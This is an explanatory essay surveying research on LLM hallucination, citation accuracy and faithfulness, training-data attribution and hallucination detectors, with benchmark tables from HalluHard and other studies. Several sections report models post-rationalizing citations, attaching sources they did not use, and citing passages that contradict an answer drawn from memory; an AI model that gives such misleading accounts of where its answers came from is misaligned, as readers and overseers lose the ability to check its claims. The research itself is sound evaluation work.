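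In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tested how models respond when a document contradicts their own answer. They collected more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, each with a document that contained the answer. They then changed the answer in each document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and gave the results to six models, including GPT-4o. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was far from the truth, and more often when their own answer had a low probability.

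This is a reasonable way to treat documents of uncertain quality, but it fails in two situations. A slightly wrong drug dosage looks plausible, so the model copies it. A correct document about a sudden change, such as an abolished charge, may look implausible to a model that learned the old rule from thousands of examples, so it may keep the old rule. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh documents against their training differently, but no fixed balance between the two would be right in both situations.

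Developers can tell a model to answer only from the documents it is given. *HalluHard* argues that tests of this ability largely measure how well a model follows instructions. That is a fair criticism of using such tests to measure hallucination in general, but someone who needs an answer from a particular contract mostly needs the model to follow that instruction.

Mixing retrieved text with what the model learned in training makes an answer harder to check, even when the answer is correct. A sentence about the Welsh rules may take its main statement from a government page and its date from the model's weights, then end with a single link that seems to support both.

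### A test with long answers and required citations

*HalluHard*, published in February 2026 by researchers at EPFL in Lausanne and institutes in Tübingen, tests for this kind of failure. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. The legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools. The research questions come from abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical questions ask about published clinical guidelines, and the coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

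After each of the first two answers, another language model read the conversation and asked a natural follow-up question, so every conversation had three turns. Outside coding, every question came with an instruction to cite a source for factual claims at the point where they appear. To limit the cost, the researchers scored 100 conversations each in law, research and medicine and all 200 in coding. They picked up to five claims at random from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject, and ran two checks on each claim. The reference check asks whether the cited work exists and matches the details given. The content check asks whether the work supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination:

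hallucination rate = hallucinated claims ÷ claims extracted and checked

In one example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and said that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was correct, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who only confirmed that the paper exists would have missed the error.

Coding needed another definition, because programmers seldom cite sources for a line of code. A whole answer counts as hallucinated if it tells the user to install a package that doesn't exist, imports something that doesn't exist, or calls a function that doesn't exist or doesn't accept the inputs given. The table shows the results for some of the models, in percent:

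| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 | 80.1 |
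| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

These figures best indicate how likely a reader who follows a citation is to find what the answer described. They are not rates of false statements. A claim fails the content check if its source supports it only in part. In law, a wrong year or page number in the citation is enough to fail the reference check, even if the statement is true. But the software extracts only claims that come with a citation, so a false sentence without one isn't counted. The judging software also makes mistakes. All the models date from the second half of 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

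Search cut Opus 4.5's average in half. It helped most in research and medicine, where the models did worst without it. It showed no benefit for GPT-5.2-thinking in law or for Opus 4.5 in coding. Both did slightly worse with search, though the differences are small enough to be chance.

Separate figures for the two checks, which the paper gives for the research questions, help to explain what search changed. Subtracting the share of claims that failed the reference check from the overall rate leaves the claims that cited a real work which did not support them:

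| Model (research questions) | Missing or misdescribed reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, nearly all of the improvement from search came from better references, and the share of claims that misreported a real work barely changed. With Opus 4.5, search reduced both kinds of failure, but unsupported claims about real works still outnumbered bad references by three to one.

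The researchers give a plausible reason. Search engines easily find a paper's title and abstract, but the details are often in a PDF that the models could not open from the search results. The model then has to fill in the contents from its weights or the abstract. Claude also cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT cited more research papers, so part of Claude's lead may come from citing sources it could read in full. This is a sensible strategy as long as an encyclopedia covers the question.

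Hallucination rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. The researchers suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 wrong references from the first turn (20%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). That is too little repetition to explain the whole rise. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for finer detail, which is harder to support. In coding the rate fell over the turns, and the researchers noticed that the tasks became narrower, from building a program to fixing a single function.

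More reasoning helped some models, but not steadily. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reason longer tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

### What users of finished products get

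Results from a test that calls a model directly can differ from what people see in a product, where the company chooses the documents, the search engine and the instructions. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for one such product, AI Overviews, which generates the summaries that appear in most Google searches.

Search should work well in legal research tools, since their makers own large, well-kept collections of cases and statutes. Some makers advertised their products as free of hallucinated citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) by putting about 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, which had no legal database. Most of the legal questions in *HalluHard* come from this study.

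"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that did not support what it said. A correct answer without a citation counted as incomplete. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions and GPT-4 on 43%. Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions and Westlaw's tool to 42%. Ask Practical Law AI, the other Thomson Reuters product, had a low hallucination rate but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

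The errors show how retrieval can fail even with a good library. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A search for relevant text will easily find *Casey*, which did set out that standard, but whether a judgment is still good law depends on later judgments. Asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise and supplied a reason, although she had joined the majority. The companies have changed these products since the tests in 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to their current quality. But overruled cases remain a problem for any system that ranks documents by how well they match a question.

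News poses a similar problem, but the facts change faster. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists asked about current events and requested answers based on their own organization's reporting where possible. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, and context, and counted it as faulty if it had a significant problem with any of these.

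Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. ChatGPT, for instance, named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. The 45% can't be compared directly with the rates for legal tools, because an accurate answer could still be counted for lacking context. The sourcing figure is more useful for readers who want to know whether a claim has a source behind it, although it also includes true statements with poor attribution.

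Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, adds something that a single round of questions can't measure. Full Fact is a British fact-checking charity. Over ten weeks, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day, and for the first report they assessed repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The assessors used five criteria:

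- factuality, which includes avoiding hallucination and representing the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency between days and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter for democracy

The results were better than those in the news study, although the two studies used different questions and standards. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind some of the most sensitive questions. Their mistakes often concerned rules that change over time or differ from place to place. They presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, like the imagined answer to the user in Cardiff. The chatbots also credited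 sources inconsistently, and one failed to give a coherent answer at all. Chatbots did worse in an earlier trial in 2026, in which Full Fact reports that they made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims.

A chatbot may give an outdated rule because it relied on the model's weights without searching, or because its search returned an old page. In the second case, the answer may be fully grounded, and a reader who opens the link will learn that the rule has expired only if the page gives a date or someone has corrected it. A chatbot's answers also change from day to day, so a user who gets the right answer on Monday has little assurance that another user will get it on Sunday.

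### Can an agent look up every statement?

A high error rate without search matters more for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, than for a chatbot that answers one short question. Developers sometimes object to hallucination tests that switch search off, since they train their models to use search in finished products. The objection is fair for the chatbot, which can look things up, but weaker for agents, because an agent may make hundreds of factual assumptions before anyone sees a result. If 1% of them are wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 assumptions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

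Search fees are a minor obstacle. The checking program in *HalluHard* can run up to five searches per claim, and the searches for ten answers with about 120 claims cost roughly $0.11. Most of the expense comes from having a model plan the searches and read the results. At up to 1,500 words of evidence per claim, checking those ten answers could require reading 180,000 words. The whole procedure still cost about a third as much as giving the same job to an OpenAI model with its own web search, and prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall. The expense is trivial for a legal memo but a real constraint for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The delay is also a constraint for an agent that must wait for each check before it takes the next step.

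Some statements also can't be confirmed by searching for them one at a time. The researchers gave up claim-by-claim checks for code because a function may be defined elsewhere in the same answer, so a web search for its name finds nothing even though the code is fine. An agent can do better by running the code to see whether it works. It should do this in isolation, because attackers can publish harmful software under package names that models are known to invent.

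The obvious compromise is to search only when it is worth the cost. If e₀ is the error rate without a search, e₁ the error rate with one, H the harm from an error and c the cost of searching, then a search pays when

(e₀ − e₁) × H > c

The rates for Opus 4.5 give a rough idea of e₀ − e₁, although they compare a model with and without access to search rather than single statements with and without a lookup. On research questions, the difference is 0.840 − 0.296 = 0.544, so a one-cent search would pay for itself if an unsupported claim did more than about two cents' worth of harm. In coding, the difference is 0.257 − 0.290 = −0.033, so by this measure even a free search would not have been worthwhile.

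To apply the rule, however, an agent has to estimate e₀ for each statement, and its estimates are likely to be wrong for the statements that most need checking. *HalluHard* also tested models on 350 short questions about obscure and invented things. One asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real artwork by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which doesn't exist. The models declined more often when the artwork or paper was invented and guessed more often when it was real but little known. The paper suggests that a little-known work may leave enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess, but not enough to get it right. An agent that searches only when it seems to lack knowledge could therefore skip the search for "Surface 6" and make up the measurements.

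A developer can require a search for certain kinds of statement, such as measurements, dates, quotations, legal rules and references, regardless of the model's confidence. This takes more searches than selective search, because the agent will also look up many things it already has right, but far fewer than checking every sentence. The agent would look up the measurements of "Surface 6" on the gallery's page, however familiar the title seemed.

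## Does a citation show where an answer came from?

Suppose the agent looks up "Surface 6" and puts a link to the gallery's page next to the measurements. The link can still mislead in three ways. The page may not exist. It may exist but give different measurements, or none. Or it may give the stated measurements even though the model wrote them from its weights without using the page.

A reader can catch a missing page by clicking the link. Lawyers who filed invented cases in court skipped this step. An unsupported claim takes longer to catch because the reader has to find the relevant passage, and *HalluHard* found that such claims outnumbered bad references when models could search. Even if the page supports the claim, the reader can't tell whether the model used the page, because the answer and the link look the same either way.

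### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited source supports the claim, and faithful if the source affected what the model wrote. Their formal definition counts a citation as faithful only if it is also correct, but their examples treat the two properties separately, so a citation can have both, neither, or only one of them.

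A model might answer "Berlin" to the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved passage states that Berlin is the capital, and another only praises the city's nightlife.

| | The model used the passage | The model did not use the passage |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the answer | It takes "Berlin" from the passage about the capital and cites that passage | It answers from its weights, then cites the passage about the capital because it agrees |
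| The passage does not support the answer | The nightlife passage prompts it to write "Berlin", and it cites that passage | It answers from its weights, then cites the nightlife passage because the word "Berlin" appears there |

Wallat and colleagues call the case in the right-hand column post-rationalization, where the model already has an answer and then attaches a passage that seems to fit. Some systems are designed to work this way, writing the whole answer first and then searching for pages that support it. Their citations can be correct but not faithful. When a model reads the passages first and writes its citations along with the answer, the citations may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

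### Moving a citation with four words

If a model cites a passage because it used it, a few stray words added to some other passage should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues turned this into a test. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it in September 2026, and one of their cases shows the steps:

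1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite. Here they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film.
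3. The model answers the same question again. It named Ledger as before but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and had not changed.

Wallat and colleagues ran the original test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They counted the reruns in which the model repeated its earlier statement. When the planted words were in an unrelated passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for relevant passages that the earlier answer had not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

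These rates have no baseline, so they don't show how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added a control, in which the model gets the same input without the planted words:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

For relevant but uncited passages, the second share is zero. Removing the added words restores the original input, and because the model always picked its highest-scoring next token, it then gives its original answer, which does not cite the passage.

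The control makes a large difference for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words, and in every case without them, because the researchers had chosen the passages for being cited. Counting only citations attached to the sentence in question gives a more meaningful 11% to 20%.

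### Does training on correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Their developers had trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. If this training also taught the agents to cite the passages they used, their citations should move less often than those of the base model. The researchers gave every model the same passages for about 500 questions from each of four collections. The table shows how often the citation moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage.

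| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was measurably better than the base model. R-Search was worse on all four collections, but only the difference on RAGTruth, 3.0 percentage points, was too large to be explained by chance. Rates on RAGTruth may be low because its passages come from the wider web instead of Wikipedia, or because its answers are longer.

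The lack of improvement makes sense because an agent that names Heath Ledger gets full reward whether it cites the article about him or the cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, an improvement of that size would have halved the rate, so the study could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. It also removed the agents' ability to search so that every model had the same evidence. Agents that choose their own pages might cite differently. The unfamiliar format may also have affected the agents, which replied "I don't know" to between 15% and 52% of the questions, depending on the model and the collection. All four models are small by current standards.

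The base model's rates are also far below the 57% for Command R+. Part of the gap comes from which reruns are counted, since Khan and Bhuyan include every rerun, even if the planted words don't reappear in the answer. Command R+ repeated its earlier statement in 63% to 70% of reruns. If the citation were counted as unmoved in all the other reruns, the 57% would fall to between 36% and 40%, still more than twice the base model's rates. The remaining difference may come from the models, the prompts or the choice of planted words.

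The meaning of a moved citation is open to dispute. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to cite the passages might be following its instructions when it cites that one. In the Ledger case, a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to supporting the answer, and a hurried person might cite it too. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves but did not check by hand how often it applies. The test also doesn't show where the name "Heath Ledger" came from. The model may have read it in passage 1 both times and only attached the wrong number the second time.

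### How a model decides to cite

The moved citations suggest that models choose a passage partly by matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found such a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice each, once with a document that gives the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if it used it.

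The researchers then copied the activity of one part of the network from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. For each run they compared the scores of two possible next tokens after the answer, the opening bracket of a citation and a full stop:

D = score of "[" − score of "."

effect of a part = (D after copying − D with the irrelevant document) ÷ (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document)

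An effect of 1 means that copying this part's activity into the run with the irrelevant document makes the model as likely to cite as it is with the relevant one.

Whether the model cites a source depends on many parts of the network. Early layers detect that the name in the question, "Uganda", has already appeared in the document. The question is the same in both runs, but copying the activity at that one word from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. Layers 10 to 20 process this signal further, and later layers raise the score of the bracket. Disrupting one component in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could reliably produce a citation by itself.

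The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences on the citation, although one would expect it to matter most if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that, while the model produces the answer, a separate process may choose the citation, relying heavily on whether the question and the document mention the same name.

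Their evidence that these components control citing is strong. Amplifying them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers, and weakening a related set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. The evidence that citing is separate from answering is weaker, because they did not trace how the model produces the answer and can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also mapped the mechanism in only one small model, with one short document at a time. When a question comes with five passages that all mention Uganda, the model can't choose between them by matching that name alone.

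### Did the answer come from the page or from memory?

A more direct way to find out whether a model used its documents is to change their contents. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for answers containing a date or other number that also appeared in the retrieved passages, replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that reports the false number must have taken it from the passages, while one that repeats the original is answering from its weights.

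In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037, the correct year, but cited two of the passages, which contradict that answer. In another case, the passages wrongly dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated their error, writing that Apple released it on June 29, 1967.

Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers with a clear result came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these answers carried a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages, so the presence of a citation did not indicate where an answer came from.

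The rate also depended on how far the researchers moved the dates:

| Distance of the false date from the true one | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the standard setting) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the top row is the best guide to ordinary use. Even that row covers only cases where the model's memory and the passages disagree. When they agree, as they usually do, both may contribute to the answer, and it may have no single origin. Still, the 7B model usually followed the passages even when it could give the original number without them, adopting the false number in 191 of 220 such cases.

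The measured rate depends heavily on details of the method. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they fixed this and dropped questions that contained the number, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often. But in about a quarter of its cases, the largest model (14B) responded more usefully, giving the number from the passages and warning that it looked wrong. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it reported that year and added that the information might contain an error. Nobody has run this test on the much larger commercial models. They may answer from memory more often because they know more, or they may be better at pointing out the conflict.

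### Tracing an answer back to training text

When an answer comes from the weights, its origin lies somewhere in the training text. Khalifa and colleagues added identifiers to that text before training so the model could cite them. Other researchers try to find the origin afterwards.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) is a tool that searches the entire training data of the open OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps those least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. For each one, it fetches up to ten documents and ranks them by relevance. A typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. The search is fast because it uses an alphabetical index of the training text, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

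When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in OLMo's training data and displayed the documents that contained them. For most web documents it also gives the address of the original page, so a reader can judge the source and check an answer that came without one. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as citations that support it.

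This warning is justified because a well-known fact appears on many pages, and the model may have learned it mostly from pages that phrase it differently. The same words can also appear in a sentence that means the opposite, such as "It is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon." Invented statements can match real text too. If a model generates the unsupported claim that Lora Johnston "was born on March 12, 1987", the tool may find those words in biographies of other people, none of which is a source for her birthday.

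A missing match is also weak evidence that an answer didn't come from a particular source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in longer pieces of code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, because the new names broke the text into short fragments that many files share.

Influence functions try to measure cause instead of wording. They estimate how a model's answer would change if developers had trained it without a particular document. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers use an approximation:

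influence of document z on answer a ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) describes how training on the document would push each of the model's weights, and g(a) does the same for the answer. The matrix H corrects for how sensitive the model's overall loss is to each change. Without this correction, a document scores high if it would push the weights in the same direction as the answer. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does for language models. H is also far too large to compute exactly.

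*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on a range of tasks. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, had more success with an improved version, which they applied to an eight-billion-parameter model and its full training text of 160 billion tokens. To check the scores, they trained the finished model for one more step on a high-scoring passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. Their method was best at finding passages that had this effect, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact.

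Models often learn to give an answer from text that doesn't support it. Many influential passages only strengthened general expectations about names or kinds of fact. For example, a page about other American colleges that never mentions Carleton College could make a model more likely to place Carleton in the United States. The gap between influential text and supporting text narrowed as models and training data grew.

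In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence scores by retraining. They removed the sentences that express a fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and trained a second model without them. If only the first model had learned the fact, the fact must have come from those sentences, so a good method should give them high scores. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text.

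A commonly repeated fact may have no single source document to find. If a thousand pages state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, removing any one of them barely changes the model, so each has an influence close to zero even though the model learned the fact from them collectively. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used invented facts, whose only possible sources were the documents that stated them, and found that redundant copies and distracting documents both made tracing less accurate.

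*HART* (Liang and Wang, 2026) describes a system that traces hallucinations to evidence that helps a reader correct them. The system takes a false passage from an answer, assigns it a type and a likely error mechanism, and searches nearly 35,000 documents from Wikipedia and official websites for evidence on the same point. It ranked suitable evidence first for 80% of the false passages from one model and 75% from another. This evidence doesn't show where the error came from, because the system predicts the mechanism from the passage's wording and never examines the training text or the inside of the model.

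### When a supporting source is enough

One could reply that readers need only a source that supports the claim, and don't need to know what led the model to make it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) accept this for some purposes. They call a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it helped cause the model to produce it, and they argue that answering questions and checking facts require only corroborative sources.

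This is right for a reader who opens the source and can judge it. If the gallery's page gives the dimensions of "Surface 6", the reader has good reason to believe them, however the model produced them. The answer is grounded by the definition used here. Historians do the same thing when they remember a date and then look up a reference for it.

But a careful historian also changes the date if the reference disagrees, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 1037 and cited passages that gave 1866. A model that looks for passages that agree with its answer can also leave out evidence against it. A chatbot might remember the English rule on prescription charges, retrieve one page about England and one about Wales, and cite only the English page to the user in Cardiff. The page supports the answer, so a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong. A model that cites its sources faithfully can make the same mistake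 if the system finds only the English page, but a model that answers from memory can make it even when the Welsh page is in its input.

A supporting source is also not enough when the question is about the model or its training data. Worledge and colleagues give the example of paying authors whose work contributed to an answer. A page that supports the answer may be by someone else. A person who has asked a company to delete their data needs to know whether it still affects the model, which they can't learn by finding the same facts on another website. Developers who want to remove an error need to find the training text that caused it.

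Some tasks call for both kinds of source. A lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract needs current local law to support each clause. The lawyer may also want to know whether the wording came from contracts written for another state, since such a clause could be lawful but unsuitable.

The cause also matters to anyone who relies on documents to keep a system up to date. Suppose a hospital gives a chatbot its dosage guideline, and the chatbot cites the right page every time but takes the doses from its weights. Nobody will notice as long as those doses match the guideline. When the hospital lowers a dose, the chatbot may keep giving the old one with a link to the new page. The hospital can check for this beforehand by changing a few doses in a test copy of the guideline and asking again, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates.

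## Can software catch ungrounded claims before anyone reads them?

The hospital can test its chatbot with altered doses before putting it into use, but it can't repeat that test for every answer its staff receive. For that it would need a detector, a program that examines each answer and warns about claims that seem unsupported. There are four main kinds:

| Kind of detector | What it needs | Main weakness |
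|---|---|---|
| Entailment check | The answer and a source document | It accepts errors in the source |
| Claim splitting with web search | The answer and a search engine | It accepts errors that web pages repeat, and some evidence is out of its reach |
| Repeated sampling | Several answers to the same question | It accepts errors that the model makes every time |
| Internal probe | The network's activity while it writes | It does worse on repeated errors and unfamiliar topics |

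Entailment checks and web searches look for a source. Sampling and probes only estimate whether the model is likely to be wrong, so they can pass a correct birthday that the model states from its weights, even though the reader has no source for it.

### Comparing an answer with its source

An entailment check uses a network trained to classify whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Given the news article about TechCorp, it should classify "Jane Smith is TechCorp's chief executive" as supported and "TechCorp performed strongly" as contradicted.

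HallDetect, from Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, applies such a network to one claim at a time:

1. A small language model splits the answer into claims. It copies the original wording, because a paraphrase might silently correct an error.
2. The software divides the source in five ways, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. One claim may rest on a single sentence and another on a whole page.
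3. The entailment network compares the claim with all 31 pieces, and the software computes

claim score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

4. If every claim scores above zero, the software combines the n scores into

hallucination score = 1 − (score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ)^(1/n)

and flags the answer if the result is above 0.5. If any claim scores zero or less, it flags the answer at once.

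Suppose a summary has three claims. Two have clear support and score 0.95, while the third adds a year that the article neither supports nor contradicts, and scores 0.01. The hallucination score is 0.79, so the software flags the summary. If the same year appears in a summary with nine well-supported claims, the score is only 0.40 and the software doesn't flag it. But if the year had scored −0.01 instead of 0.01, the software would have flagged both summaries. The method is better at catching contradictions than unsupported additions.

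Precision is the share of flagged answers that really contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On news summaries, HallDetect's F1 ranged from 0.734 to 0.771, depending on which language model split the claims. Its recall was at least 96%, but its precision was only 58% to 64%. When the researchers gave the entailment network the whole article and the whole summary at once, precision rose to 83% but recall fell to 52%, because one false detail makes little difference to the verdict on a long text.

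Dialogue was much harder for HallDetect. Its best version caught 94% of the hallucinated summaries of conversations, but only 22% of its flags were correct. Oukelmoun and colleagues say this is not good enough for practical use, though HallDetect did better than the other detectors they tested. They ran all the detectors with small, compressed models on a home computer's graphics card and did not test MiniCheck, the most similar existing detector.

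A developer can also give a large language model the source and the answer and ask whether the source supports the answer. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. It needs no special training, but it costs more to run, and its result can depend on the wording of the request.

### Searching the web for each claim

If an answer comes without source documents, a detector has to find its own evidence. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced a well-known detector called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). It splits the answer into self-contained claims, and a language model writes a Google query for each one. The model uses the results to write the next query, and after five searches it decides whether they support the claim. SAFE works well for facts that appear in encyclopedias, but it reads only the short previews in the search results, which can leave out the evidence.

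The judge in *HalluHard* reads the pages themselves and stops searching when it has enough evidence. To test it, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took them about ten hours. The table shows how often the programs agreed with the students' joint verdicts, and how often the students agreed with each other:

| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does it support the claim? |
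|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| *HalluHard* judge and students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Software can easily check whether a paper exists, but checking whether the paper supports the claim is harder. On the harder check, the *HalluHard* judge disagreed with the students on about one claim in eight. Its lead over SAFE is only about seven claims, all from one subject, so the test is too small to show which is better.

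SAFE also accepts a claim that its search results support, even if the answer named no source. A developer could then attach the page SAFE found, which would give the reader a correct but unfaithful citation.

### Asking the same question again

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, checks a model's answer without using a source or a search engine. It has the model answer the same question several more times and measures how much the new answers contradict each sentence of the first. A model that has learned Lora Johnston's birthday should keep giving the same date, while one that is guessing should give different dates. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used in their scoring experiment relies on the same idea.

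Farquhar and colleagues developed a more precise measure, semantic entropy, and published it in *Nature* in 2024. The software collects a number of answers, often ten, and puts those with the same meaning into one group. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "May 30" and "the thirtieth of May" count as one. It then computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

where p(g) is the probability of group g, which one can estimate by its share of the answers. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If five give one date, three another and two a third, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The detector flags answers with high entropy.

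Measuring entropy across repeated answers fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. GPT-J's answer that Tim Mitchell was born in London might be such an error, if the association with London is strong enough. Ten answers of "London" have an entropy of 0, the same as ten answers of "Detroit", the correct city.

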